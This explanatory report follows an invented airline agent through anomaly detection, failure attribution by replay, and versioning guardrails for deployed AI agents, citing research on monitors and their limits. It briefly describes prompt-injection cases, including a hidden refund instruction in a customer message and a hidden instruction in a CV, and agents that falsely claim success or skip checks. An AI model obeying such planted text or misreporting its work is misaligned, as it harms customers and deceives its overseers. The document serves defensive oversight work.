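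| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer network intrusions. He assumed two intrusions a day, which together left traces in 20 of the day's million log records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

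Tests with many bad runs hide how often a detector's alerts would be wrong when bad runs are rare. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that 60% of one model-based detector's alerts were right on a test set where 8.1% of runs were bad. The detector caught 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. If only 10 in 100,000 runs were bad, the same rates would make about one alert in 600 right.

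The false-alarm rate can also vary with the material being checked. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors that look for planted instructions in what an agent reads. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30% and 67% of harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. These detectors are classifiers, not baselines, but the gap is another reason for the airline to measure false alarms on its own runs.

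### Unusual runs and bad habits

An unusual run may be harmless. A run with 30 booking lookups may be for a school group, and a storm can cause a burst of legitimate refunds.

A harmful run can also look ordinary. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers finding unapproved agents on company computers, describes two programs with the same behaviour but different permission. An agent and an ordinary program run the same script in the same way, and only the outside service they connect to differs. A detector that uses behaviour alone must flag both or neither. Similarly, if a baseline records only tool calls, a refund that a supervisor approved looks identical to one that nobody approved.

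A baseline can include bad behaviour from the start. If the airline began recording while 2% of its refunds were wrong, that error rate would count as normal. When the airline then switched on its refund rule, refunds for flown flights would suddenly stop, and that change would count as the anomaly.

Agents' ordinary habits may include skipping checks. *TraceDance* (2026) built tests from 252,557 recorded sessions of two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Models passed 67.9% of the tests that required a well-formed tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required a check before going ahead. *TraceDance* searches the sessions for situations linked to a chosen bad behaviour, so the 8.1% doesn't measure how often agents skip checks in general. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent's usual behaviour is right.

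The airline can reduce the problem by checking the recorded runs against its written rules and removing any that broke one before it builds the baseline. It could also add artificial runs with known correct outcomes. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by exercising programs deliberately and by recording them in live use. Live runs include situations that no tester would think of, but somebody has to check them for mistakes, and mistakes that break no written rule will probably stay in the baseline.

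### How slow drift escapes notice

Drift is easier to detect in an agent that runs often. An agent with 50,000 runs a week and a refund rate of 4% would average 2,000 refunds a week, with a standard deviation of about 44 from chance alone. A week with 2,200 refunds would stand out. At the same rate, an agent with 100 runs a week would average 4 refunds, and a week with 7 could easily be luck.

Now suppose refunds rise by 25 a week. If the airline compares each week with the one before, it will probably never notice, because two ordinary weeks often differ by 60. After a year there would be about 3,300 refunds a week. If the airline instead compared each week with a fixed baseline of 2,000, the rise would pass three standard deviations in about the sixth week. Real weekly counts vary more than this because a storm affects many customers at once, so the airline would need a wider limit and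 would notice the rise later.

Axelsson mentions a related weakness in systems that keep learning while in use: an attacker can teach them to accept misuse as normal. The same could happen by accident if the airline automatically added each week's runs to its baseline. A fixed baseline avoids this but goes out of date when fares, seasons or customers change. The airline could keep both, using recent weeks to find sudden changes and the fixed baseline to find slow ones. It could also require a person to approve any replacement of the fixed baseline. A model update may also change normal behaviour overnight, so the airline would have to reset the baseline afterwards.

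None of these comparisons separates a change in the agent from a change in its customers. To tell them apart, the airline can give the agent the same 200 invented requests every week in a test copy of the booking system. If refunds rise both on live traffic and in the test, the agent or its tools have probably changed, but if they rise only on live traffic, the change is probably in the customers or their flights. Models can respond differently to the same request each time, so the airline needs to repeat each test several times.

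### Making the alerts worth reading

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was so little used to detect network intrusions despite years of research. They argued that it is better at recognising things similar to known examples than at finding something new, and that mistakes in this field have unusually serious consequences. Their advice, as listed in Stanford lecture slides, includes narrowing the system's scope, preferring classification to outlier detection, processing alerts before anyone sees them, and giving analysts information that speeds their work.

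Narrowing the detector's scope can raise the base rate of harm. If all ten harmful runs involve refunds, the airline can restrict the detector to the 4,000 runs in 100,000 that pay one. With the same error rates, staff would get about 40 false alarms and 9.5 real alerts, so nearly one alert in five would be real. The false-alarm rate might be higher among refunds, which are less routine than simple enquiries. The airline would also need another check to catch harm elsewhere, such as a passport number in a message.

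A separate baseline for each role helps for a similar reason. Starting a program is normal for the airline's coding agent and would be alarming from its customer-service agent, but it would look fairly common in a baseline that pooled both. Forrest and colleagues built a separate baseline for each program. But separate baselines are each built from fewer runs, and the baggage agent may not have enough for a stable estimate.

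Where the airline has labelled examples of a fault, it can use a classifier, as advised. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a small classifier for runs in which an agent claims success but has failed, such as by promising a refund and never paying it. On τ²-Bench, the classifier caught 72% of these cases by flagging 10% of runs, while the best language-model judge caught 13%. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms, and the paper calls the classifier "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor". These figures imply that the fault occurred in about 7% of runs. If it were a tenth as common, only about one alert in 12 would be real.

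Staff can then rank the remaining alerts by consequence. A £900 refund without a lookup should come before an unusually long enquiry about luggage, even if the enquiry has the higher anomaly score. Each alert should include the reason the run scored highly and a link to the run's trace, so that staff can start looking for the cause.

The response can also be milder than a block. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alert, which is costly, and ignoring them all. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built a Linux extension that slows down unusual program behaviour. The airline could hold an unusual refund for an hour while someone checks it. A false alarm would then delay the customer only briefly, and the airline could still stop the refund if the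 alarm was real.

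## How can a failure be traced to its source?

The airline's staff can use an anomaly score to choose which run to open, but they still have to work out what went wrong in it. Suppose the agent refunded £180 for a flight that had landed two hours earlier. The error appeared when the agent issued the refund, but an earlier step may have caused it, such as a booking lookup that returned an old status. The booking system's supplier may be responsible for that, or the airline may be, if it knew that statuses can be out of date.

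### Where an error appears and where it begins

An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can continue fluently after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. The team answered five at step 19, but the correct number was six. One agent had correctly retrieved a ranking from the web at step 12, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. The mistake came at step 16, when another agent compared the rankings, left out *Demon Slayer* and counted the film below it instead.

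*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example much closer to the airline's. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls issue_refund and writes a confirmation. Shah argues that it is a mistake to trace the failure to that call, because it only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

### What could be at fault

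The airline's wrongful refund could have come from any of these sources:

| Possible source | How it could lead to the refund | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It overlooked the status "flown" | The lookup returned the right status |
| Instructions | The prompt left out the refund rule | The prompt in use that day |
| Retrieved data | A help page still gave last year's rule | The page as the agent received it |
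| Tool | get_booking returned an old status | Departure records from another system |
| Another agent | The baggage agent wrote "refund agreed" | The message, and any approval behind it |
| Guardrail | It allowed the call | Its verdict and the facts it checked |
| Approver | A supervisor approved the wrong booking | The approval and what the screen displayed |

An investigation that assumes the model caused a failure will sometimes be wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

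If a guardrail was supposed to stop such refunds, the airline also has to find out why it didn't. It can work through four questions in order:

1. **Did the refund reach the guardrail?** Staff can compare the payment company's statement with the guardrail's log. If the log has no entry for the refund, the check probably never ran, and the airline has to move or add an enforcement point.
2. **Did a rule cover it?** The policy in force that day may have said nothing about flown flights. In that case the guardrail worked as designed, and the gap is in the policy.
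3. **Was the verdict wrong?** Staff can run the check again on the recorded facts. They need the status that the guardrail read at the time, since the booking system may have corrected it since.
4. **Did someone ignore an alert?** If the guardrail flagged the refund and a supervisor let it through, staff should look at what the alert contained and how many others the supervisor handled that day.

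Researchers disagree about whether to blame a check that misses an earlier mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake, because the run could still have recovered until the checker failed. If the model misread the status and the guardrail then allowed the refund, Zhang and colleagues would blame the model's step, while Chen and colleagues would blame the guardrail's. The airline would do better to record both, because repairing only one would leave either a model that proposes wrong refunds or a guardrail that allows them.

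### What it means for a step to cause a failure

Zhang and colleagues call a step in a failed run a "decisive error" if correcting it would have made the run succeed. The test replaces the action at that step with a correct one, keeps the earlier steps unchanged and adjusts the later steps to follow from the correction. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

The definition describes a run that never happened, so someone has to either carry it out or imagine it. In most studies, a person or a language model imagines it by reading the trace and judging which correction would have helped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a trace cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

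A large set of recorded attacks on agents illustrates the problem. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful content arrived in a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the harmful content that way, so the first figure is almost no evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. Similarly, if nine in ten of the airline's wrongful refunds came after a booking lookup, that alone would not be a reason to suspect the lookup, because nearly all of the airline's proper refunds come after one too.

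### Testing a cause by replay

In a replay, an investigator restores a run to a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. The investigator also reruns it without the change, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

Suppose the trace shows that get_booking returned "confirmed" for a flight that had already landed. In a test copy of the system, the investigator restores the run to the point just after the lookup. With "confirmed", the agent issues the refund in 18 of 20 reruns. With "flown", it does so in 3 of 20. The estimated effect of the old status is:

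18/20 − 3/20 = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75

The old status raised the chance of a refund by about 75 percentage points in this situation, but that doesn't mean the booking system was 75% to blame. The agent also had a separate fault, because it still refunded a flown flight in three of the reruns where it had the correct status.

Shah's software can change a run in five ways to test different possible causes of a failure. Replacing a tool's result, as in this example, tests the tool. Editing the context tests the instructions or a retrieved document, and switching to another model tests the model. An investigator can also force a particular action, or have the same model choose again with nothing changed. If choosing again often avoids the refund, the outcome depended partly on chance at that step or later.

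Choosing again at one step also gives the model a new chance at every later step. Suppose the model decides to refund in half of all reruns, and always carries out its decision. Half of the reruns that start from the greeting will avoid the refund, although the greeting had nothing to do with it, while none that start after the decision will. Shah therefore names the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. Zhang and colleagues name the earliest decisive step, so the methods can give different answers for the same run.

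### Chance and joint causes

Estimates from only a few reruns can mislead. With 20 reruns of each version, as above, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 0.46 to 0.87, so the old status clearly mattered, but the size of its effect is uncertain. With five reruns of each, four refunds against one would give an estimate of 0.6, but the interval would reach zero, so the old status might have had no effect.

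Some failures need two faults at once. Suppose the model misread the status and the guardrail let the refund through unchecked because its lookup timed out. If the investigator corrects either fault alone, there is no refund, so each fault has an effect of 1. The effects add up to 2 for a single refund.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It starts with a run in which both the model and the guardrail work, then introduces the faults one at a time. If the model's mistake comes first, the run doesn't fail until the guardrail times out, so the method attributes the whole failure to the timeout. In the opposite order, it attributes the whole failure to the model's mistake. Averaging over both orders assigns half of the failure to each fault.

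Shah tested this method on an artificial system that failed only if two steps both went wrong. Those steps received scores of 0.44 and 0.45, an irrelevant step scored about zero, and the total was close to the correct 0.91. The calculation therefore works where the answer is known, but Shah did not validate it on failures of real agents. It can also require a lot of computation. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations of original and redrawn choices, and testing each one 20 times would take more than 20,000 runs, so Shah's software tests a random sample of step orders instead.

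An equal split also doesn't settle what to repair or who is responsible. The airline may be able to fix the timeout in an afternoon but have no way to retrain the model.

### What a replay can't restore

The airline can't send a real payment in each of 40 reruns. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses stand-ins that return prepared results. The airline could use a stand-in for issue_refund, but a rerun may take a path that the original run didn't. If the agent looks up a second booking, for example, the trace has no recorded result to return. Once the agent replies differently, the customer's later messages no longer apply either, so someone has to simulate her replies.

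The restored conversation must also match the restored systems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against correcting an error in the agent's history after it has already changed the outside world. If the investigator deletes a refund from the conversation but leaves it in the booking database, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen. The investigator should restart from a point before the refund or correct both the conversation and the database.

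Even an apparently exact copy of a run may behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state at 24 points in runs of an agent benchmark, continued from each point with a fixed program instead of a language model, and compared the results with the original run. Simulated tools failed at random. In one test, the restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original.

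The final outcomes matched in every case even before the repair, so an investigator who checked only outcomes would have missed the differences. It is unclear how much such differences would matter if a language model made the decisions. Still, the experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to compare an unedited replay with the original run before changing anything. Comparing two replays with each other can hide an error they share. A company that rents its model may not get an exact match even from an unedited replay, and would then have to compare how often each outcome occurs.

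### Failures without a decisive step

In many failures, no step made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of simulated airline and retail agents. For each run, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in 66 runs, or 11%. The share was almost 40% for the airline tasks and about 2% for the retail ones.

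In most of the other runs, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. These failures are omissions, like the refund that the agent promises but never pays, and an omission is hard to trace to a particular step. The agents in this study were weak, completing only 64 of 660 runs, and stronger ones may fail in other ways.

When no decisive step existed, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that named the last step without reading anything was therefore right between 67% and 96% of the time. On the failures that replay could confirm, it did little better than chance. A supplier that advertises 80% accuracy at finding faulty steps should also report how well this rule does on the same runs.

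### How well models find the faulty step

Replays take time, so the airline needs a way to choose which steps to test. One option is to have a language model read the trace and pick out a step that likely caused the failure.

Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of tracing a failure to its source. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web searches and file reading. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. Automatic methods correctly identified the agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the step in at most 14.2%.

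*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o correctly named the agent responsible for the failure in 60% of the runs from one part of a benchmark, but the step where the agent went wrong in only 7%. It often named the right agent for the wrong reason. The 60% is also less impressive than it looks because the runs involve only about four to six agents on average.

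Later studies report better results. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with much fuller records. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 126 of the Who&When runs, and Deng and colleagues tested their own method on all 184.

| Study and method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
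| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and replay | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 126 | – | 45.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The studies used different runs and models, so the fairest comparisons are within a single study. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model found the right step almost twice as often when it could read each agent's inputs and the system's configuration as well as the agents' outputs. They also judge that at least 21% of the original Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably from the outputs alone. This is another reason for the airline to keep the exact result that get_booking returned.

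Replay added only three percentage points, or about seven runs, which could be due to chance. In that experiment, a model picked suspect steps from the trace and then tested them by replay, so replay could help only if the step that caused the failure was among them.

Deng and colleagues' DeFA traces a failure without rerunning the agent. A language model maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, marks the suspicious steps and traces how each error spread. It then chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure. When simply asked to read the whole trace, the same model found the right step in 17.9% of runs, so most of the improvement comes from the method. The advantage almost disappears if a near miss is good enough. DeFA came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of runs, compared with 68.5% for the model alone. Staff who plan to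 read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from DeFA.

DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers planted one known error in each run. Those runs seem much easier, since asking the simple question was enough to find the right step in 69.7% of them. DeFA still identified the type of error in only 41% of them.

### What CatchBench adds

A poor result in tracing a failure can mean that the method is weak or that the record doesn't contain the answer. Zhao and colleagues designed CatchBench to examine what an auditor can find out from the agent's configuration alone before a run, from the steps so far during the run, and from the full trace afterwards.

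Before a run, an auditor can look for permissions the agent doesn't need. Across 1,187 configurations, flagging every permission scored 0.60 on F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the best language-model judge scored about 0.70. Zhao and colleagues found and reported a flaw in their benchmark. In one of its six sources, the permission the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged all the others got a perfect score on that source without using their names.

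In simulated customer service, no method for detecting failure during a run reached 0.70 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even with the whole run available. Several methods reached 0.70 in software tasks, but much of the signal came from the length of the run. The airline's work is more like customer service, so the airline shouldn't count on an early warning.

After a run, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45.2% of cases, compared with 21.1% for the best method that didn't use a language model and 11.9% for random guessing. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests. Stronger models alone have not solved the problem, so the airline should treat a model's answer as a suggestion about where to start a replay.

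### AgentDoG's attribution scores

*AgentDoG* offers another way to choose suspects. It measures how much each step raised the probability of the action under investigation. If a is the action and T≤i is the run up to step i, the score of step i is:

Δᵢ = log π(a | T≤i) − log π(a | T≤i−1)

Here π is the probability that a model gives to the action. If the probability of the refund was 2% before the booking lookup and 40% after it, the lookup scores ln(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0. A complaint that raised that probability from 1% to 2% scores only 0.7.

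The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring steps. It removes the sentence to measure how far the probability falls, then gives the model only that sentence to measure how much of the probability remains. The sentence's score is the sum of the two results. In one case study, an agent that screened job applications had arranged an interview for a candidate whose CV contained a hidden instruction, and that instruction got the highest score.

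A high score means that a step influenced the outcome, but not necessarily that it was a mistake. In another case, a user asked an agent to send money to Zhang Wei, a name shared by three of the user's contacts. The agent assumed the user meant a colleague. The step containing this assumption scored 0.40, while the harmless contact search before it scored 0.73. The search made the payment more likely but wasn't a mistake, so someone still has to judge which influences were improper.

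The scores also depend on which model supplies the probabilities. In the case studies, AgentDoG itself supplied them, and the model it was trained from gave different scores for the same steps. If the airline's agent runs on another model, the scores describe what would have influenced AgentDoG. The evidence is a few case studies that did not measure accuracy, so the method is less well tested than DeFA.

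### When the log doesn't name the agents

An investigator may have only the final text, with no record of who wrote which part. This could happen if several agents contributed to a report on a lost bag and somebody pasted it into an email. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, in which each agent's choice of words carries a faint statistical pattern linked to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can use these patterns to estimate which agent wrote each passage.

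With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identities, its agent-level accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5%, while other methods reached at most 4.2%. The two ranges use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much accuracy was lost. But without identities, the method is wrong more than three times in four, which is too often for an investigator to reasonably assign blame based on its results.

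The method also works only if the patterns were added before the failure. It identifies the author of a passage but not the reason for an action, and Nian and colleagues say it can't repair an altered log or check whether an agent followed a policy. For the airline, recording each agent's name at the time is simpler and far more reliable.

### Who has to answer for the failure

A successful replay identifies a cause of the failure, but responsibility also depends on what each party had promised, what it knew and what it could have prevented.

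Suppose replay confirms that the old status caused the refund. If the booking system's supplier had promised to update statuses within minutes of landing, it broke that promise. If its contract allowed three hours, the airline, as deployer, chose to let an agent issue refunds based on information it knew could be late. The model's developer bears little responsibility for this run, because the refund was reasonable given the status the model received. The airline could, however, report to the developer the 3 refunds in 20 made despite the status "flown". It would still have to explain why it had relied on the model to follow a rule that code could enforce.

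A supervisor who approved the refund may share responsibility, but a human approval shouldn't automatically shift the blame from the company to its most junior employee. Sharing responsibility seems fair if the screen showed the landing time and the supervisor ignored it. If the screen showed only a booking number and an Approve button, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the approval process.

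Customers usually deal only with the company that deployed the agent and can't be expected to investigate its suppliers. That company may have to compensate a customer first, as Air Canada did over its chatbot. To try to recover the money from a supplier, it then needs evidence of where the fault began.

That evidence is hard to gather when agents delegate work. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent passes a task to a second, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service. The service returns sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call, but not the first agent's request or the reason for choosing the add-on. An investigator would probably blame the second agent, because it is the only one in the record. Aegis, the recording system described earlier, also captures who made a call but not the full chain of requests behind it.

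A unique identifier for each agent, like the registration on an aircraft, would help trace a failure. It has to distinguish running copies as well as versions, since the airline might run 50 copies of its customer-service agent at once. Another program could use an agent's identifier, so the identifier is good evidence only if the agent's system can also prove that it belongs to that agent.

Signed delegation also records who gave an agent permission and for what. Nian and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues for delegation tokens, signed digital permits with rules that software can read. The airline's supervisor could sign a token letting the customer-service agent refund up to £180 on one booking before the end of the day. The payment system would check the signature and limits before paying. If the agent delegated the refund to another agent, it would pass on a token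 with the same or stricter limits.

Such a token would help settle some disputes quickly. If the agent paid £280, the supervisor could prove that the approval covered only £180, and the airline would have to explain why the payment system accepted more. But Nian and colleagues point out that these tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. If the supervisor signed because get_booking had displayed an old status, the refund would be wrong even though the token was valid.

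## Can guardrails change quickly and stay accountable?

Suppose the airline gives its customer-service agent a fifth tool, issue_voucher, for issuing credit towards a future flight. The refund check doesn't cover vouchers, no written rule mentions them, and the behavioural baseline comes from runs that contained none. If the airline launches the tool before updating its oversight, the agent may issue vouchers to customers who aren't entitled to them. If the airline rushes the updates, it may later be impossible to tell which rule applied to a particular voucher or who approved that rule.

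### What forces a change

A new tool is one of several events that can put a guardrail out of date:

| Event | Example at the airline | What may need revising |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the agent's model | Baseline, thresholds, tests |
| New tool | The agent can issue vouchers | Rules, enforcement points, log fields |
| Revised rule | Long delays now justify a refund | Refund check, denial message, tests |
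| Newly found failure | The booking system starts marking flown flights "used" | Refund check, with a test for the new status |

Smaller edits can matter as much as a new model version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) mentions adjusted prompts and changing document collections alongside new model versions. In an example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a prompt update dropped a policy reminder, and the score for policy violations in a pre-release test rose from 0 to 0.12. The remedy was to restore the old prompt and add a test for similar mistakes.

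The airline should therefore treat a change to a prompt or permission as a release, just as it would new code. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) likewise includes prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the items a company should identify in each release of an agent.

### From draft to release

The airline can keep its rules as text files in a version-control system, which is software that stores every version of a file and the name of whoever changed it. Suppose it wants to relax version 7 of the refund rule, so that customers can get a refund for a flown flight that landed more than five hours late. The change could go through five steps:

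1. A member of staff copies version 7 and edits the copy, which becomes version 8. Version 7 stays in force. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a classifier that can serve several agents, uses this method so that a failed draft never alters the policy in use.
2. A program applies version 8 to stored runs and lists every verdict that differs from version 7's. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) calls this a "decision diff". If a refund for an on-time flight appears in the list, the draft contains a mistake.
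3. Version 8 runs in shadow mode on live refunds, logging its verdicts while version 7 continues to decide.
4. Version 8 takes over a small share of refunds, then a larger one. Before this starts, the airline decides which results would stop the release, such as more than one wrong block in 200 refunds.
5. If those results occur, the airline restores version 7.

Stored runs and live traffic reveal different mistakes. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. Isolated tests found 60% of the faults caught before release, and shadow mode found the other 40%. The split may differ for guardrails, but testing on stored refunds still has limits. For example, if the airline never logged landing times, the program can't apply version 8 to old refunds.

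Version 8 doesn't block anything during the shadow-mode trial, so staff can't see whether the agent would respond to a block by trying another tool. A short trial also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate.

A rule that works well alone can cause problems when combined with others. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) combines policy scores with the formula 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), where πⱼ is the violation score, from 0 to 1, that policy j gives an action. If three policies each give a refund 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. A fourth policy with the same score raises it to 0.59. If the guardrail intervenes at 0.5, adding the fourth policy blocks the refund, even though each policy gave it a low score. Staff should therefore trial a new policy with all the existing ones switched on.

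Restoring an old rule doesn't recover money already paid out, and it can bring back an old fault. Suppose version 8 also recognised the booking system's new status "used". Version 7 checks only for "flown", so restoring it would allow refunds for those flights. The airline should record which tool versions each rule works with, and restore compatible versions together.

An emergency may not leave time for all five steps. If wrong refunds are going out, staff should be able to suspend issue_refund within minutes and review that decision afterwards. Relaxing a rule can usually wait for the full process, since a late refund is easier to put right than a mistaken one.

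### What each verdict should name

During a gradual release, two refunds with the same facts can get opposite verdicts on the same afternoon if one is checked under version 7 of a rule and the other under version 8. An auditor therefore can't tell from the date alone which version applied. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tool wrappers and policy in every trace. For a model-based guardrail, the log should also include the guard model, its prompt and its threshold.

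The guardrail version that staff last saved may not be the one in force. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that reports the saved and enforced versions separately, so that administrators can see when a change takes effect. If an update fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last version that worked. Logs should record the enforced version with each verdict.

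A rule can also exist before it applies. *VeriWeave Govern* separates the date when a legal source becomes available from the date when its provisions take effect. If the airline publishes a fare rule in September that takes effect on 1 November, a refund in October should still follow the old rule.

An auditor who has the right versions and facts can rerun a rule-based check and get the same verdict. A model-based verdict may be impossible to reproduce because the provider may have withdrawn the model or the model may answer differently the second time. The airline should therefore keep a record of the original verdict.

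The auditor also needs to know who proposed each change, who approved it, why, and what the tests found. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* saves a policy change and its record in a single operation, so neither can be saved without the other. These records need the same protection as the rest of the audit trail.

### One policy package for several agents

OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) shows how a company can give several agents the same policy. Its example is an investment firm with a front-desk agent and three specialist agents. The shared policy covers personal data, harmful content, attempts to override an agent's instructions, and questions unrelated to the firm's work. The firm keeps the policy in Git, a version-control system, and each project installs it with one command.

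OpenAI recommends putting universal rules in the central package and rules about one subject in per-agent guardrails. This division is the same as a shared core with local additions.

The guide lists a "full audit trail via Git history" among the benefits. Git history shows how the policy changed, but not which version an agent was running. An installed package normally stays the same until somebody upgrades it, so the baggage agent could still be using March's policy in June. Slow upgrades do prevent one bad policy from reaching every agent at once. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a design in which changes reach all agents immediately, which avoids a mixture of versions but spreads a mistake just as fast.

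OpenAI advises companies to test every policy change automatically. Every guardrail scored 100% on its 21 example cases, but only three of those cases contained harmful content, so the airline would need a much larger test set.

The guide also includes a program that adjusts thresholds automatically. At a threshold of 0.95, the guardrail against attempts to override instructions caught six of eight attempts. The program lowered the threshold to 0.90, and the guardrail caught all eight. In the same log, the program also lowered the off-topic guardrail's threshold in two steps, from 0.95 to 0.85, which made that guardrail stricter. The example test cases have no labels for off-topic questions, so the program seems to have treated the missing labels as poor performance. A person reviewing the change could have noticed this before the stricter guardrail blocked anyone's question.

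### When to rebuild the baseline

The airline needs a new behavioural baseline when it deliberately changes what counts as normal, for instance by adding a tool or switching models. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes preparing a separate baseline for each model before a migration. A rise in alerts alone does not justify rebuilding the baseline. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends running new tests when tool calls drift, which can help staff find the cause before they rebuild the baseline.

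Suppose the agent handles 50,000 runs a week and used to issue 2,000 refunds. After the launch of issue_voucher, it issues 1,500 refunds and 1,000 vouchers. Perhaps 500 customers took a voucher instead of a refund, as the airline intended, and the other 500 vouchers went to people who would previously have received nothing. Some of those extra vouchers may be justified, but the agent may also be giving away credit to end complaints. If the airline builds its new baseline from these runs without examining them, the extra 500 vouchers a week will count as normal.

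Reading a small random sample first would catch a common fault. If a tenth of the vouchers were wrong, a sample of 50 would include at least one wrong voucher more than 99% of the time, though rare faults need larger samples. Staff can also run the weekly test requests on both the old and new versions of the agent and investigate any difference they can't attribute to the new tool.

It helps to change one thing at a time, because if a new model and the voucher tool arrive in the same week, nobody can tell which caused a shift in the agent's behaviour. The airline should also keep the old limits on behaviour that the change shouldn't affect, such as the number of bookings the agent opens per customer. It should store the old baseline and have someone outside the agent's development team approve the new one.

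### How AGrail learns new checks

Some guardrails revise their own checks as they run. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this with two copies of a language model and a memory of earlier checks. When the agent proposes an action, the first copy finds the stored checks for similar actions and adds, merges or rewrites them. The second copy deletes any check it considers redundant, wrong or obstructive, then carries out the rest by reasoning or by calling a tool. AGrail saves these remaining checks to memory and blocks the action if any of them fails.

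For a new tool such as issue_voucher, AGrail could create a check that the amount matches the customer's request. It couldn't work out that the airline requires a three-hour delay unless somebody supplied that rule. In one test, Luo and colleagues supplied rules such as a ban on car rental for users without a driving licence, and AGrail had to learn which checks the rules required.

In a test with agents that operate a computer, AGrail running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped every planted instruction and blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. The same model with a simpler prompt blocked half of the harmless actions. The test had only 27 harmless tasks, so 4.4% is about one task.

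The evidence that AGrail benefits from learning is mixed. On a test of website rules, a memory that kept updating raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 95.6% to 99.1%. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the main results show a rise from 67.9% to 84.1%, but the appendix gives 74.1% for what appears to be the same test. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also had a standard deviation of about eight points when the researchers shuffled the cases, though current models may be steadier.

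Learning also takes time. AGrail, running on GPT-4o, missed about 7 of 80 attacks on a web agent, all within the first 30 steps. Luo and colleagues attribute these early misses to a learning phase, though the order of the attacks might also explain their timing. At the airline, mistakes made during learning would mean real vouchers issued in error.

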